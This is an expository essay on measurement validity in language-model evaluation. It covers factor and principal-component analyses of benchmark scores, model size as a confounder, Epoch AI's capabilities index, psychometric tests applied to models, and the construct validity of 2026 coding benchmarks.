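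The *ADELE technical blog* treats one study's three factors and the other's single factor as conflicting results, and attributes the conflict to unmet preconditions of factor analysis, such as a broad enough set of tests. The results may conflict less than they seem to, because Burnell and colleagues' three factors correlated with each other at 0.22 to 0.51, so a general factor could lie behind them. Exploratory analysis also doesn't determine a unique set of factors. Replacing the factors with weighted sums of the same factors, and adjusting the loadings to match, gives exactly the same fit. These equivalent versions can have one dominant factor or several of similar size.

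### Predicting new scores from old ones

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) focused more on predicting how stronger models would perform than on what the scores meant. They collected standard benchmark results for 77 models from 21 families, which are sets of models that a developer trains in the same way at different sizes. They summarised the results using *principal components*, weighted sums of scores chosen to capture as much of the variance as possible. The first component captured nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together captured about 97%.

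To predict performance on a new task, they used the equation

log[p / (1 − p)] = α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃,

where *p* is the share of the task a model gets right, the *S* values are its three components, and α and the β values come from models that have already taken the task. The logarithm turns a straight line into an S-shaped curve, which is needed because no score can go below 0% or above 100%. Within a family, the components rise in proportion to the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Families differ in how much capability they get for the same computing power.

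Ruan and colleagues fitted the equation to 47 weaker models and tested it on 30 stronger ones. It predicted several abilities, such as unscrambling words, that other researchers had described as appearing suddenly in large models. Its predictions were much better than those based on computing power alone. With a similar method, they predicted GPT-4's results on tests of AI agents from models that scored more than ten points lower. They published their equations in May 2024 and checked them against 20 new models four months later. The predictions for the abilities described as appearing suddenly held up well.

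This is good evidence of criterion validity, and stronger than most because the predictions were published in advance. It is weaker evidence of construct validity. Ruan and colleagues named their components general, reasoning and programming capability after looking at the weights, but the predictions would have been just as accurate under any other names.

### Model size as a confounder

Developers can make a model better at nearly everything by making it larger and training it on more text. Two benchmarks may therefore correlate because both reflect model size, even if they have nothing else in common. In Burnell and colleagues' data, the logarithm of size correlated at 0.70 with comprehension and at about 0.5 with the other two factors. Ilić and Gignac's general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model). Size also confounds correlations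 between safety scores and capability.

A *partial correlation* estimates what would remain among models of the same size. Suppose that two benchmarks correlate at 0.75, and that each correlates at 0.8 with the logarithm of size. With size held fixed, their correlation is

(0.75 − 0.8 × 0.8) / √[(1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.8²)] = 0.11 / 0.36 ≈ 0.31.

Most of what looked like convergent validity came from comparing big models with small ones.

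Even the remaining 0.31 may not come from a shared ability. A model's scale includes the amount of text it was trained on as well as its number of parameters. Suppose true scale correlates at 0.866 with both benchmarks. That would explain the whole correlation between them, because 0.866² = 0.75. A parameter count that correlates at 0.92 with true scale would then correlate at about 0.8 with each benchmark, as in the example, and the calculation would still leave 0.31.

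Holding model size fixed can also remove real differences in ability. In a group of children aged six to sixteen, reading and arithmetic scores correlate partly because older children are better at both, but their skills are real and age helped produce them. Similarly, if greater size improves a model's reasoning, the adjustment removes some of that improvement from the comparison. The adjustment helps researchers tell two abilities apart, but it doesn't show that the larger model lacks either of them.

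Release date causes the same problem. Epoch AI points out that a 2019 model will score below a 2025 model on almost any benchmark, so benchmarks whose results span many years tend to correlate more strongly. The same benchmarks might give different rankings of models released within a few months of each other.

### Kearns's structured capabilities model

In the master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tried to combine the two approaches. Factor models leave out the size of the language models, while principal components have no error term, so they treat a benchmark's quirks as part of the models' capabilities. Kearns's *structured capabilities model* is a factor model in which a language model's size influences the factors.

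The data came from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had tested 4,576 open models by the time it closed to submissions in March 2025. Kearns took the 4,395 models with complete results and used their scores on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, whose creators selected tasks on which no model had yet beaten the average human rater. One task is to detect sarcasm, and another is to keep track of objects that people swap.

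Kearns first corrected the scores for guessing and put them on a scale without an upper limit:

b′ = β + (1/α) × log[(b − c) / (1 − b)].

Here *b* is the share of correct answers, *c* is the share a model would get by guessing, and β and α describe how hard the task is and how sharply scores rise with ability. On a task with two options, with β = 0 and α = 1, a score of 75% becomes 0 and a score of 95% becomes 2.2. (A score at or below the guessing rate has no value under this formula and needs separate treatment.)

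The rest of the model has two equations:

capability = w × log(n) + residual,

b′ = loadings × capabilities + error.

The number of parameters is *n*, and *w* is how much a capability grows with it. Models of the same size can differ in capability because of the residual, and models with the same capabilities can get different scores because of the error. Kearns estimated five capabilities.

### Fit with and without size

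To find out whether size helped, Kearns fitted the model to the converted scores with and without it.

| | Without size | With size | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative fit index (higher is better) | 0.984 | 0.978 | Without |
| RMSEA, an error measure (lower is better) | 0.062 | 0.068 | Without |
| AIC (lower is better) | 222,038 | 218,743 | With |
| BIC (lower is better) | 222,703 | 219,439 | With |
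| Shared variance explained by the three largest factors | 41%, 37%, 14% | 41%, 36%, 14% | About equal |

The first two rows show how well each version reproduces the correlations. The version with size does slightly worse, perhaps because it must also account for each task's relationship with size, and can do so only through the five factors. AIC and BIC score a model on how probable it makes the data, with a penalty for extra parameters. Kearns concluded from these two scores that the structured model was the better explanation.

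That conclusion is too strong. Including size adds five parameters, which raise the AIC by 10, while the better fit lowers it by about 3,300. But the other version did not include the sizes, so the improvement mainly shows that a model's size helps to predict its scores, which researchers already knew from scaling laws.

Kearns also argued that the general factor in earlier studies actually reflected model size. On the raw scores, a plain factor model produced one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance, and the structured model did not. However, the last row of the table shows that the dominant factor also disappears when the scores are converted and size is left out, which suggests that the conversion broke it up, rather than accounting for size.

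Other results in the thesis also count against the idea that the dominant factor is just model size, measured by the number of parameters. Size explained only 47% of the variance in that factor. When Kearns removed the effect of size from every task, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still about as high as the average correlation among human cognitive tests, which Ilić and Gignac put at 0.45 to 0.50. Differences in training data may account for some of what size doesn't explain.

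### Prediction on tasks left out

In the second, harder experiment, Kearns left out one of the 19 tasks and estimated the capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the weakest 80% of scores on the missing task to learn how it depended on those capabilities, and tried to predict the strongest 20%. Kearns repeated this for every task and compared the predictions with those based on Ruan and colleagues' components and on model size alone.

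| Method | Average squared error | Without the temporal sequences task |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.16 | 0.89 |
| Principal components | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Size alone | 3.56 | 2.35 |

The structured model had lower error than principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant in Kearns's test (p = 0.64), which treated the two sets of errors as unrelated samples. Since both methods predicted the same tasks, it makes more sense to compare them task by task. Doing so with the published errors gives a p-value of about 0.18, which is still weak evidence. About 70% of the total difference comes from one task, in which a model works out when somebody could have gone somewhere.

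The two methods also differ in several ways, so even if Kearns's had clearly done better, the comparison would not have shown which difference was responsible. Kearns's method has an error term, includes size, and converts the scores before extracting capabilities, whereas the components came from raw scores.

Both methods did far better than model size alone. Whatever the factors and components represent, they contain information about models that parameter count doesn't. This is probably the most useful finding in the thesis, and it fits poorly with the claim that earlier methods had mistaken size for capability.

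### Whose scores, and what to call the factors

The weakest correlation between two of Kearns's tasks is 0.11. If the 4,395 models were independent, the margin of error would be about 0.03, and this correlation would be clearly above zero. But many models on the leaderboard are slightly modified copies of others. If there were only 64 independent cases, one for each architecture, the margin would be about 0.25, and the correlation could easily be zero. The true number of independent cases is unknown but lies between 64 and 4,395.

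Ilić and Gignac discarded 85% of their models to remove close copies, partly by comparing names. Their results were similar with 591, 1,599 and 2,415 models, which suggests that close copies did not create the general factor. The remaining 591 models aren't necessarily independent, though, since many developers start from the same few base models.

It is also unclear which models these samples represent. Kearns notes that companies may release only the models that do well in their own tests, and that the population of models changes quickly. The leaderboard contained only open models, and its operators closed it because its benchmarks did not cover newer models' reasoning or their work as agents. The scores of the leading models of late 2026 could have a different structure. Researchers often can't adjust for these models' size, and Ruan and colleagues had no figures for the computing power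 used to train even the earlier GPT-4.

Researchers then have to name the factors, which Burnell and colleagues admit is somewhat subjective. Kearns's largest factor loads most strongly on counting objects, reading a table about penguins, working with dates and recommending films. These tasks have no obvious ability in common and may just be the easier ones. Each of Kearns's three main factors begins to rise at a larger model size than the one before, as we would expect if the analysis had partly sorted tasks by difficulty.

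Kearns considers the factors valid estimates of capabilities, as far as BIG-Bench Hard allows, but recommends confirmatory analysis as the next step. A researcher who thinks the third factor is the ability to keep track of changing situations could write new tasks that require it, both easy and hard, and predict their loadings before testing any model. If the easy tasks loaded on the first factor instead, that description of the third factor would be wrong.

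### How Epoch AI's index treats general capability

The best-known attempt to reduce the whole table to one number is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method because benchmarks quickly become too easy, which makes it hard to compare models released years apart. They assumed that

score = 1 / (1 + exp[−α(C − D)]),

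where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If it is half a unit above and α is 2, it scores 73%.

The computer finds the values that best match all the known scores. The original table had 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, so about four-fifths of it was empty. Models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models. If an old model and a newer one were both tested on benchmark A, and the newer one was also tested on the harder benchmark B, the old model can be compared with models tested only on B. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on the index, which it likens to an IQ test, and requires at least four scores for each model.

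This method assumes a general factor, so it would give each model one number even if there were ten unrelated abilities. Ho and colleagues write that capability being a single number "is of course not the case", but they kept the assumption because it was simple and worked fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, the predicted scores explained an average of 71% of the variance in the actual scores, though they had used those same scores to fit the statistical model.

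The errors have a pattern. On a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a similar pattern using principal component analysis. The first component captured about half the variance. The second, which was only borderline significant, was highest for models that were good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics, and the five highest-scoring models on it were all Claude models.

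The same post gives two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability affects performance on tasks that seem unrelated. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve them all at once. Both produce a table in which all the scores correlate. In Borsboom's terms, the index would measure a real attribute in the deep world, while in the contingent world it would be more like socioeconomic status, a useful total that doesn't correspond to any single attribute.

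The Claude pattern slightly supports the contingent explanation, because it suggests that Anthropic's work on coding did not improve mathematics as much. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that recent Claude models were still better at software engineering than their general index implied, but that for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 the gap in mathematics had shrunk to within a point. A better test would be an unusual benchmark that no developer had trained for. If scores on it still followed the general index, that would support the deep explanation, but outsiders seldom know what developers have trained for.

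The choice of benchmarks also affects what "general" means. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even if every model's answers stayed the same. They think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can score low on the index despite being very good in its own field.

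Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model that scores 160 overall. Because the method puts every index on the scale of the overall index, the scores can't show whether models have improved faster at mathematics than at programming.

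## Whether human tests and psychological theory carry over to language models

Psychologists and examiners validate their tests on people. Developers give some of the same tests to language models, and readers interpret the scores as they would a person's. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, for example, compared the model's results on the SAT, the GRE and other exams with the distribution of human scores. Other researchers have used questionnaires to describe models' personalities. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, by Tom Sühr and four co-authors, compares testing models this way to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

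### What the human evidence rests on

Psychologists who build a personality test begin with a theory of which traits matter, commonly the *Big Five* (conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness, neuroticism and openness). They write questions for a particular group, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, and use factor analysis on a sample of answers to see whether each question reflects the intended trait. They then try the questions they keep on a second sample and check whether the scores predict behaviour.

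All of this evidence is about the group that took the test, and at least three parts of it may not hold for a language model. A model may have read the questions many times in its training data, while most people have never seen them. It may also agree with everything instead of using the answer scale in roughly the way people do. Finally, its answers may not form the five clusters found in people's answers, and may form different clusters or none.

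Some questionnaire items also make little sense for a model. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) point out in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* that a statement like "I like to go to parties" assumes that whoever answers has a body or a will. They gave personality and risk questionnaires and behavioural tasks to 56 models and concluded that the resulting profiles were mostly a product of the measurement.

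### Why a human-looking score proves little

Sühr and colleagues show how easily a language model can get average personality scores that do not differ significantly from people's. In one Big Five test, people answer 12 questions per trait on a scale from 1 to 5, and the human averages range from 2.89 for negative emotionality (neuroticism) to 3.66 for agreeableness. If a model answered at random, its average for a trait would have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of √(2/12), or about 0.41. About 95% of such averages would fall between 2.2 and 3.8, a range that includes all the human averages.

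When half the questions on a personality test are reversed, "strongly agree" earns 5 points for "I am outgoing" and 1 point for "I am quiet", so a model that always gives the same answer averages exactly 3 points per question. Some models answer in much this way. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* reports that models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted.

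Sühr and colleagues take their standard from Meehl, who wanted researchers to put their theories in "grave danger" of refutation. Checking whether a model scores near the human average carries almost no risk of refuting the theory that models have personalities.

A stricter test is *measurement invariance*, which requires that test takers with the same level of a trait have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. In the simplest model,

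answer = α + λ × trait + error,

where λ is the question's loading and α is the answer an average test taker gives. With invented values of α = 3 and λ = 0.8, a person who answers 4.6 is probably about two units above average in extraversion. If a model agrees with every statement by an extra 1.5 points, its α is 4.5, and the same answer suggests a level only about 0.1 above average. A balanced questionnaire hides the problem, because the extra 1.5 points on one question cancel out on its reversed partner.

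Researchers usually test invariance in three stages, which *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) lists. They check whether the two groups' answers have the same factors, then the same loadings, then the same intercepts (α). Comparing a model's average with a person's is justified only if the answers pass the last stage.

Psychological tests designed for people have often not worked the same way on language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Florian Dorner and colleagues gave a Big Five test to three models. The tendency to agree with statements shifted scores by up to 1.5 points, and the five-factor model fitted the language models' answers badly even when the usual measure of reliability was good. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg,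 2024) compared people with three models on two validated questionnaires. It concluded that the questionnaires did not measure similar constructs in the models, and that those constructs may not exist in models.

*Personality Without Persons?* used the largest of these samples, 244 models from 49 families. It first checked whether the questions suited language models. The original wording did not, but an adapted version did. Even with the adapted version, differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores, and the Big Five structure did not appear.

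The 3% figure makes the second finding harder to interpret, because test takers who are nearly alike produce low correlations even on a good test. The missing factors therefore do not prove that models lack the traits. But whether or not models have the traits, a questionnaire that barely distinguishes between them is of no use for choosing one.

### The case for human tests

Researchers get much more human-looking results when they ask a model to play many people. Mercer, Martin and Swatton gave GPT-4 biographies of 310 characters and had it answer a questionnaire as each one. The questionnaire was based on HEXACO, a six-trait theory of personality. They compared the answers with those from a 2004 human study and found a coherent and reliable personality structure.

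This is good evidence that GPT-4 has learned how human traits correlate, but it isn't evidence about GPT-4's own personality, because the differences in the answers came from the biographies. Similarly, an actor who answers a questionnaire as Hamlet and then as Falstaff may give convincing answers both times without revealing much about the actor.

*Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) tests how far such an imitation extends to new questions. The researchers gave language models numerical trait profiles and compared the loadings of their answers with people's, using Tucker's congruence coefficient,

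φ = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²),

where *x* and *y* are the loadings of the same question in the two groups. On 30 questions from training, φ was 0.986. On 20 questions that the models had not seen, it was only 0.85 to 0.87, although two halves of the human sample reached 0.988 on those questions. The correlations between traits matched the human ones closely (r = 0.95), but the researchers had built the human correlations into the profiles.

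By the usual convention, a φ of 0.85 is a fair match and 0.95 means the factors are the same. *Plausible but Not Valid* warns that random solutions can exceed 0.85 on some questionnaires. φ can also be high simply because all the loadings are positive. If four questions have loadings of 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4 in people and 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4 in a model, φ is 1.44/1.6 = 0.90, even though the two sets of loadings are uncorrelated.

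Models' moral judgements also seem to depend on familiar wording. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier work. The models' ratings of the reworded scenarios were significantly less similar to people's, though the size of the change varied by model.

A better argument for borrowing from psychology is that some of its methods predict what models do. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, note that broad traits predict specific behaviour only weakly even in people. They tested 11 leading models on four tasks, comparing the Big Five, which measures broad traits, with the Theory of Planned Behavior, which psychologists use to measure a person's intention to perform a specific action. When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation,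 the models' stated intentions matched their behaviour about as well as people's do, but their Big Five scores did not.

When the questions and the task are in the same conversation, a model can read its earlier answers and act consistently with them. When Kocielnik and colleagues separated the questions from the task, answers matched behaviour only for behaviour that did not depend on the immediate prompt. Giving the model a persona made its answers more stable but did not make its behaviour match them. Questions about specific intentions can therefore be useful within a conversation, but there is little evidence of a lasting trait that explains both the answers and the behaviour.

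### Exams have the same problem

Exams test knowledge and skill, so they don't require a model to have feelings or a social life. A model's exam score can still mean something different from a student's.

In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions*, García-Hidalgo (2026) tested 12 model configurations on 839 questions from the January 2026 exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The best configuration answered 94.8% correctly. But across questions, the share of people who answered correctly correlated at only 0.40 with the share of configurations that did.

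Some of this is a ceiling effect, because all 12 configurations got about 81% of the questions right. García-Hidalgo therefore simulated models that resembled human candidates except for being uniformly better. The simulation predicted a correlation of 0.63 (range 0.59 to 0.66), so a general advantage does not explain the result. The models had difficulty with different questions than people did. García-Hidalgo concludes that the models' scores are not equivalent evidence of human competence, but does not claim that they invalidate the exams for people.

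Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, gave a 22-question chemistry test to six chatbots, 20 times each. Averaging their published results for each question gives 76% for the chatbots and 71% for 931 high school students. Someone who saw only the totals might think the two groups knew about the same amount of chemistry. The results for individual questions look quite different:

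| Chemistry question | Students | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 6, on interpreting a diagram of particles in a solution | 92% | 48% |
| 15, on comparing volumes of gases | 78% | 37% |
| 16, on following a solution through several steps | 43% | 92% |
| 17, on conservation of matter | 48% | 98% |

The students' and chatbots' success rates across all 22 questions correlate at about −0.07. A teacher could reasonably assume that a student who scores 76% can read a simple particle diagram, but that assumption would be wrong for these chatbots.

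To find such questions systematically, Zeinfeld and colleagues used *differential item functioning*, a method that test developers normally use to look for bias against a group of people. They fitted the equation

log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃RG,

where *p* is the probability of a correct answer, *R* is the number of other questions the test taker got right, and *G* is 1 for a chatbot and 0 for a person. If β₂ or β₃ differs clearly from zero, the question behaves differently for chatbots and people of equal overall ability. As a check, they replaced the chatbots with random groups of people 50 times. On a second test, a university entrance exam in mathematics, the method never raised a false alarm. On the chemistry test, most false alarms came from three questions that also distinguished poorly between strong and weak students.

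A simpler method flagged 20 of the same questions across the two tests but gave the opposite direction for each one. This looks like a reversed label, and the raw results agree with the directions from the equation. The sample is a bigger concern, because the 120 sets of answers came from only six chatbots, run 20 times each, and repeated runs of one chatbot are not independent test takers. Half of the six chatbots were older versions.

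These comparisons were possible only because people had taken the same exams. This is a good reason to keep giving human tests to models, as long as researchers publish the results for each question and don't assume that a total score means the same thing for both groups. Sühr and colleagues accept that comparisons with people can be informative, but they object to treating the score as a measure of a human trait before anyone has tested invariance.

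### Which account of validity suits language models

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) asks which theory of validity researchers should use when they claim that a model can reason, and prefers Cronbach and Meehl's nomological network account to Borsboom's causal account and Messick and Kane's argument-based account.

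On Borsboom's account, a test of reasoning is valid for a model only if reasoning exists in the model and causes differences in scores. Freiesleben thinks it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning, as opposed to behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. A defender of the causal account could equate the capability with the behaviour, but would then lose the causal claim, because a model's behaviour on one task does not cause its behaviour on another. Freiesleben thinks it would be too restrictive to use words like "reasoning" only for people, because such words help people describe and predict what models do.

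The argument-based account avoids the question of whether a construct exists, but Freiesleben thinks it does too little to define reasoning. Kane himself thought claims about theoretical constructs usually need a network to support them. Freiesleben and Sebastian Zezulka used the argument-based approach in their 2025 work on benchmarks, but Freiesleben now describes that work as dealing with narrower constructs, such as weather forecasting.

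The distinction is sensible because anyone can compare a forecast with the next day's weather, so a forecasting benchmark needs assumptions about the data but no theory of what forecasting ability is. There is no similar check on whether a model can reason. The approaches are also compatible, since a nomological network can define reasoning and an argument can then connect a reasoning score to a decision. Freiesleben expects such arguments to become more important as attention turns to the legal and ethical consequences of benchmark scores.

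Borsboom objected that psychology had few terms that a network could identify unambiguously. Freiesleben replies that psychologists struggle to test the same people on many constructs, whereas researchers can easily run more benchmarks on the same model. More benchmarks provide more scores for each model but not more independent models, since many models are modified copies of a few others.

### Reasoning in four steps

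Freiesleben's example of a network is the *Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory* of human abilities, which has three levels. The bottom level contains narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence. The middle level contains broad capabilities, including reasoning, working memory and processing speed. The top level is a general factor that explains why people who are strong in one capability tend to be strong in the others.

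| Step | What researchers do | Reasoning as the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the network | State which tasks make up the capability and how it relates to other capabilities | Reasoning includes inductive, deductive and planning tasks, goes with working memory and is independent of emotional intelligence |
| 2. Build task benchmarks | Check that the questions represent the task, that separate benchmarks for it agree, and that scores predict relevant outcomes | Models continue sequences such as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, and a second team's sequences give similar scores |
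| 3. Check the relationships | Combine the tasks into weighted averages and correlate the capability scores across models | Reasoning scores should correlate with working memory and not with emotional intelligence |
| 4. Resolve conflicts | Revise the benchmarks or the network, then check again | If reasoning correlates with emotional intelligence, something has to change |

Most benchmark designers skip the first step and start at the second, often at its end, with a set of questions they call a reasoning benchmark. The first step would require them to say in advance which results would be evidence that the questions don't measure reasoning.

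Freiesleben says that a model with extremely high reasoning scores and very low working memory scores would conflict with the theory, but the third step might miss this conflict because it relies on a correlation across models. Suppose every model has a much worse working memory than people with the same reasoning score, and the models with better reasoning also have slightly better working memories. The correlation could still be 0.9, and the benchmarks would pass. To detect the conflict, researchers would have to compare the models' scores with people's, which requires the measurement invariance that Sühr and colleagues ask for.

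### What to revise when the data disagree

The conflict in the last row of the table is very likely to occur. Language models' scores on most benchmarks rise and fall together, so a reasoning benchmark will probably correlate with almost any other test, including one of emotional intelligence.

If the correlation is, say, 0.7, the emotional intelligence test may be flawed, perhaps because its questions are long stories that require careful reasoning. Or the nomological network may be wrong about language models, whose developers improve many abilities at once. Cronbach and Meehl faced the same choice when a prediction about anxiety failed. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

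Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because benchmark design is less mature than psychological testing. This is a reasonable place to start, but every benchmark has some flaw, so researchers could always find a reason not to revise the network. To help decide which is wrong, they could replace the stories with short questions about the same emotions. If the correlation fell to 0.2, the old test was probably flawed. If several teams' tests, in different formats, all gave about 0.7 even among models of similar size and age, the network would be more likely to be wrong than the tests. Researchers would then have to revise the network and check it on new models and benchmarks.

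### Why start from a theory about people?

Freiesleben acknowledges that the theory describes human cognition and that reasoning may occupy a different place among a model's capabilities. Freiesleben still starts from the theory because people who hear that a model can reason expect of it what they would expect of a person who reasons well, and the technical definition should match that expectation.

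By this argument, researchers can revise the network only so far, because changing it also changes what "reasoning" means in it. If they removed the link with working memory because models did not show it, their benchmark might fit the new network, but the public would still expect a model that reasons well to keep track of a long problem. After a few such changes, it would be more honest to use another word instead of "reasoning".

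Sühr and colleagues prefer to define new constructs from the ways models differ. They suspect that some human traits, such as anxiety, mean nothing for a model, and that some useful traits of models have no human equivalent. Yet they say that a claim about "machine intelligence" has to make sense within the network established for human intelligence, so the two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. A developer who applies a human term to a model should have to show that the model passes a test based on the human theory. An engineer who only wants to predict which model will fail at a task does not have to do this and may do better with new constructs.

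Questionnaires made for language models still need validation. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* used one, and found that the models' descriptions of themselves differed from their behaviour.

A theory of human psychology may hold for language models even when the test designed for humans fails. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes a study in which Ye and colleagues inferred models' values from free text instead of answers on a scale. The results largely reproduced the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges human values in a circle with compatible ones side by side. In another study, Lee and colleagues added detailed scenarios to the usual abstract statements about personality and found that traits correlated in ways that made theoretical sense. When a questionnaire fails on models, researchers should therefore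 try another way of measuring the same construct before rejecting the theory.

### Could interpretability supply the causes?

Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of AI models, might eventually find a real attribute that causes the scores, as Borsboom requires. Freiesleben considers this argument but finds the evidence too fragmentary. Researchers have identified mechanisms for things such as Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge and addition, but not for anything as broad as reasoning.

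*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* examines psychological constructs more directly. It gave 14 models real people's answers on one psychological scale and had them predict the same people's answers on six others. The models reproduced the correlations between scales but exaggerated them. The researchers found patterns of activity that matched the relationships between the scales inside the larger models with instruction training, but not in models without that training. These patterns concern what a model has learned about people's traits and, like Mercer and colleagues' characters, don't show that the model has those traits itself.

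Still, language models suit the causal account better than people do in one respect, because researchers can change a model's internal activity and repeat the same test. If weakening one mechanism made a model worse at sequences, syllogisms and planning but left its grammar and factual knowledge intact, that would be much stronger evidence for a reasoning capability than any correlation between benchmarks.

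Borsboom's definition concerns differences between test takers, so the mechanism would also have to explain why one model scores higher than another. Two models might also solve the same problems by different mechanisms. A benchmark could then measure one attribute in the first model and another in the second, even if both scored 90%.

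## Coding benchmarks in 2026: claims, tests and real work

Coding benchmarks avoid one problem with giving human tests to language models, because a program works or fails regardless of who wrote it. People also pay for working programs, so a coding score looks closer to a directly observable criterion than a reasoning score does. AI companies promote new models with these scores, and other companies rely on them to choose tools. By late 2026, however, auditors had found serious faults in two of the most widely used coding benchmarks, and software maintainers had rejected much of the code that passed the tests.

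### How tests accept or reject a change

Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-bench from the history of open-source projects, and it became the model for many later benchmarks. Each project keeps its code in a *repository*. Someone reports a bug by opening an *issue*, a developer proposes a change in a *pull request*, and the project's *maintainers* decide whether to merge it into the official code.

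The benchmark gives the issue and the repository as it was before the fix to an *agent*, a language model connected to tools for reading files and running commands. The agent writes a change, or *patch*, which then has to pass two sets of tests, as Epoch AI explains. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the original fix and passed after it, so they check whether the patch solves the problem. The pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after it, so they check whether the patch breaks anything else. The score is the share of tasks on which the agent's patch passes both sets.

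Suppose a date library silently turns 30 February into 1 March, and an issue asks for an error message instead. The developer who originally fixed this chose the message "day out of range". The tests and a good reviewer could disagree in several ways:

- The test looks for those exact words. An agent whose patch reports "invalid day" has done what the issue asked, but it fails.
- The test tries only 30 February. An agent can pass by rejecting that one date, while the library still accepts 31 April.
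- The agent remembers the original fix from its training data and passes without working anything out.
- The agent writes a correct check by copying 200 lines that the library already contains. It passes, but a maintainer refuses to merge the patch.

Better tests would solve the first two problems, and new tasks would solve the third. The fourth would remain even with perfect tests, because tests check what the code does, and maintainers also care how hard the code will be to change.

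### What the benchmarks claim to measure

Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, took nine benchmarks from the reports on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, the most recent leading models in October 2026. They excluded one, FrontierSWE, from their analysis of constructs because the post introducing it contained too little information. These are the other eight:

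| Benchmark | Tasks | What the agent does | Construct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 113 | Makes large changes from short, newly written descriptions | Software engineering (stated) |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | Resolves issues in nine programming languages | Software engineering (stated) |
| SWE-Atlas | 284 | Answers questions about code, writes tests and refactors | Software engineering (inferred) |
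| SWE-bench Pro | 1,865 | Makes changes that issues ask for | Software development (inferred) |
| FrontierCode | 150 | Completes tasks that maintainers wrote | Coding (inferred) |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 619 | Resolves issues that involve images or videos | Bug fixing (inferred) |
| Terminal-Bench | 66 | Completes complex tasks by typing commands | Command-line use (inferred) |
| Vibe Code Bench | 100 | Builds a web application from a description | Web development (inferred) |

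Only two of the eight benchmarks come with an explicit statement of what they measure. In Sjøberg and Bergersen's terms, the other six risk inadequate definition, and any benchmark that uses a narrow set of tasks to represent a broad ability risks underrepresentation. Seven of the eight use pass rates, but Berndt and colleagues point out that producing code that passes tests is evidence of being able to implement something, not necessarily of being able to understand requirements, design a system, review code or maintain it.

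Benchmarks exist for some of these other activities. In *Assessing and Advancing Benchmarks for Evaluating Large Language Models in Software Engineering*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2025) found 291 software engineering benchmarks released before June 2025, including some for requirements, design and maintenance. The three developers therefore chose to publish results for fewer activities than researchers know how to test.

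The figure of two out of eight depends on how strictly one reads the papers. For FrontierCode, for example, Berndt and colleagues inferred "coding capability", but they also note that the benchmark concerns "mergeable code", which another reader might have accepted as a stated construct. One researcher extracted the constructs, with help from a language model, and Bean and colleagues' reviewers had agreed little better than chance on whether a paper defined what it measured.

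Vibe Code Bench, the exception to pass rates, has a browser agent test each application through a series of workflows, such as creating an account. A workflow passes if at least 90% of its steps succeed. The benchmark's 964 workflows have 10,131 steps in total, or about ten each, so a typical workflow can pass with one failed step. An online shop's workflow could pass even if the payment step failed, although most customers would consider that a failure.

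Berndt and colleagues also checked what seven of the benchmarks record about each task. Six give the repository and four give the programming language, but only two record difficulty. Terminal-Bench includes an estimate of how long an expert would need, and SWE-bench Pro marks hard tasks.

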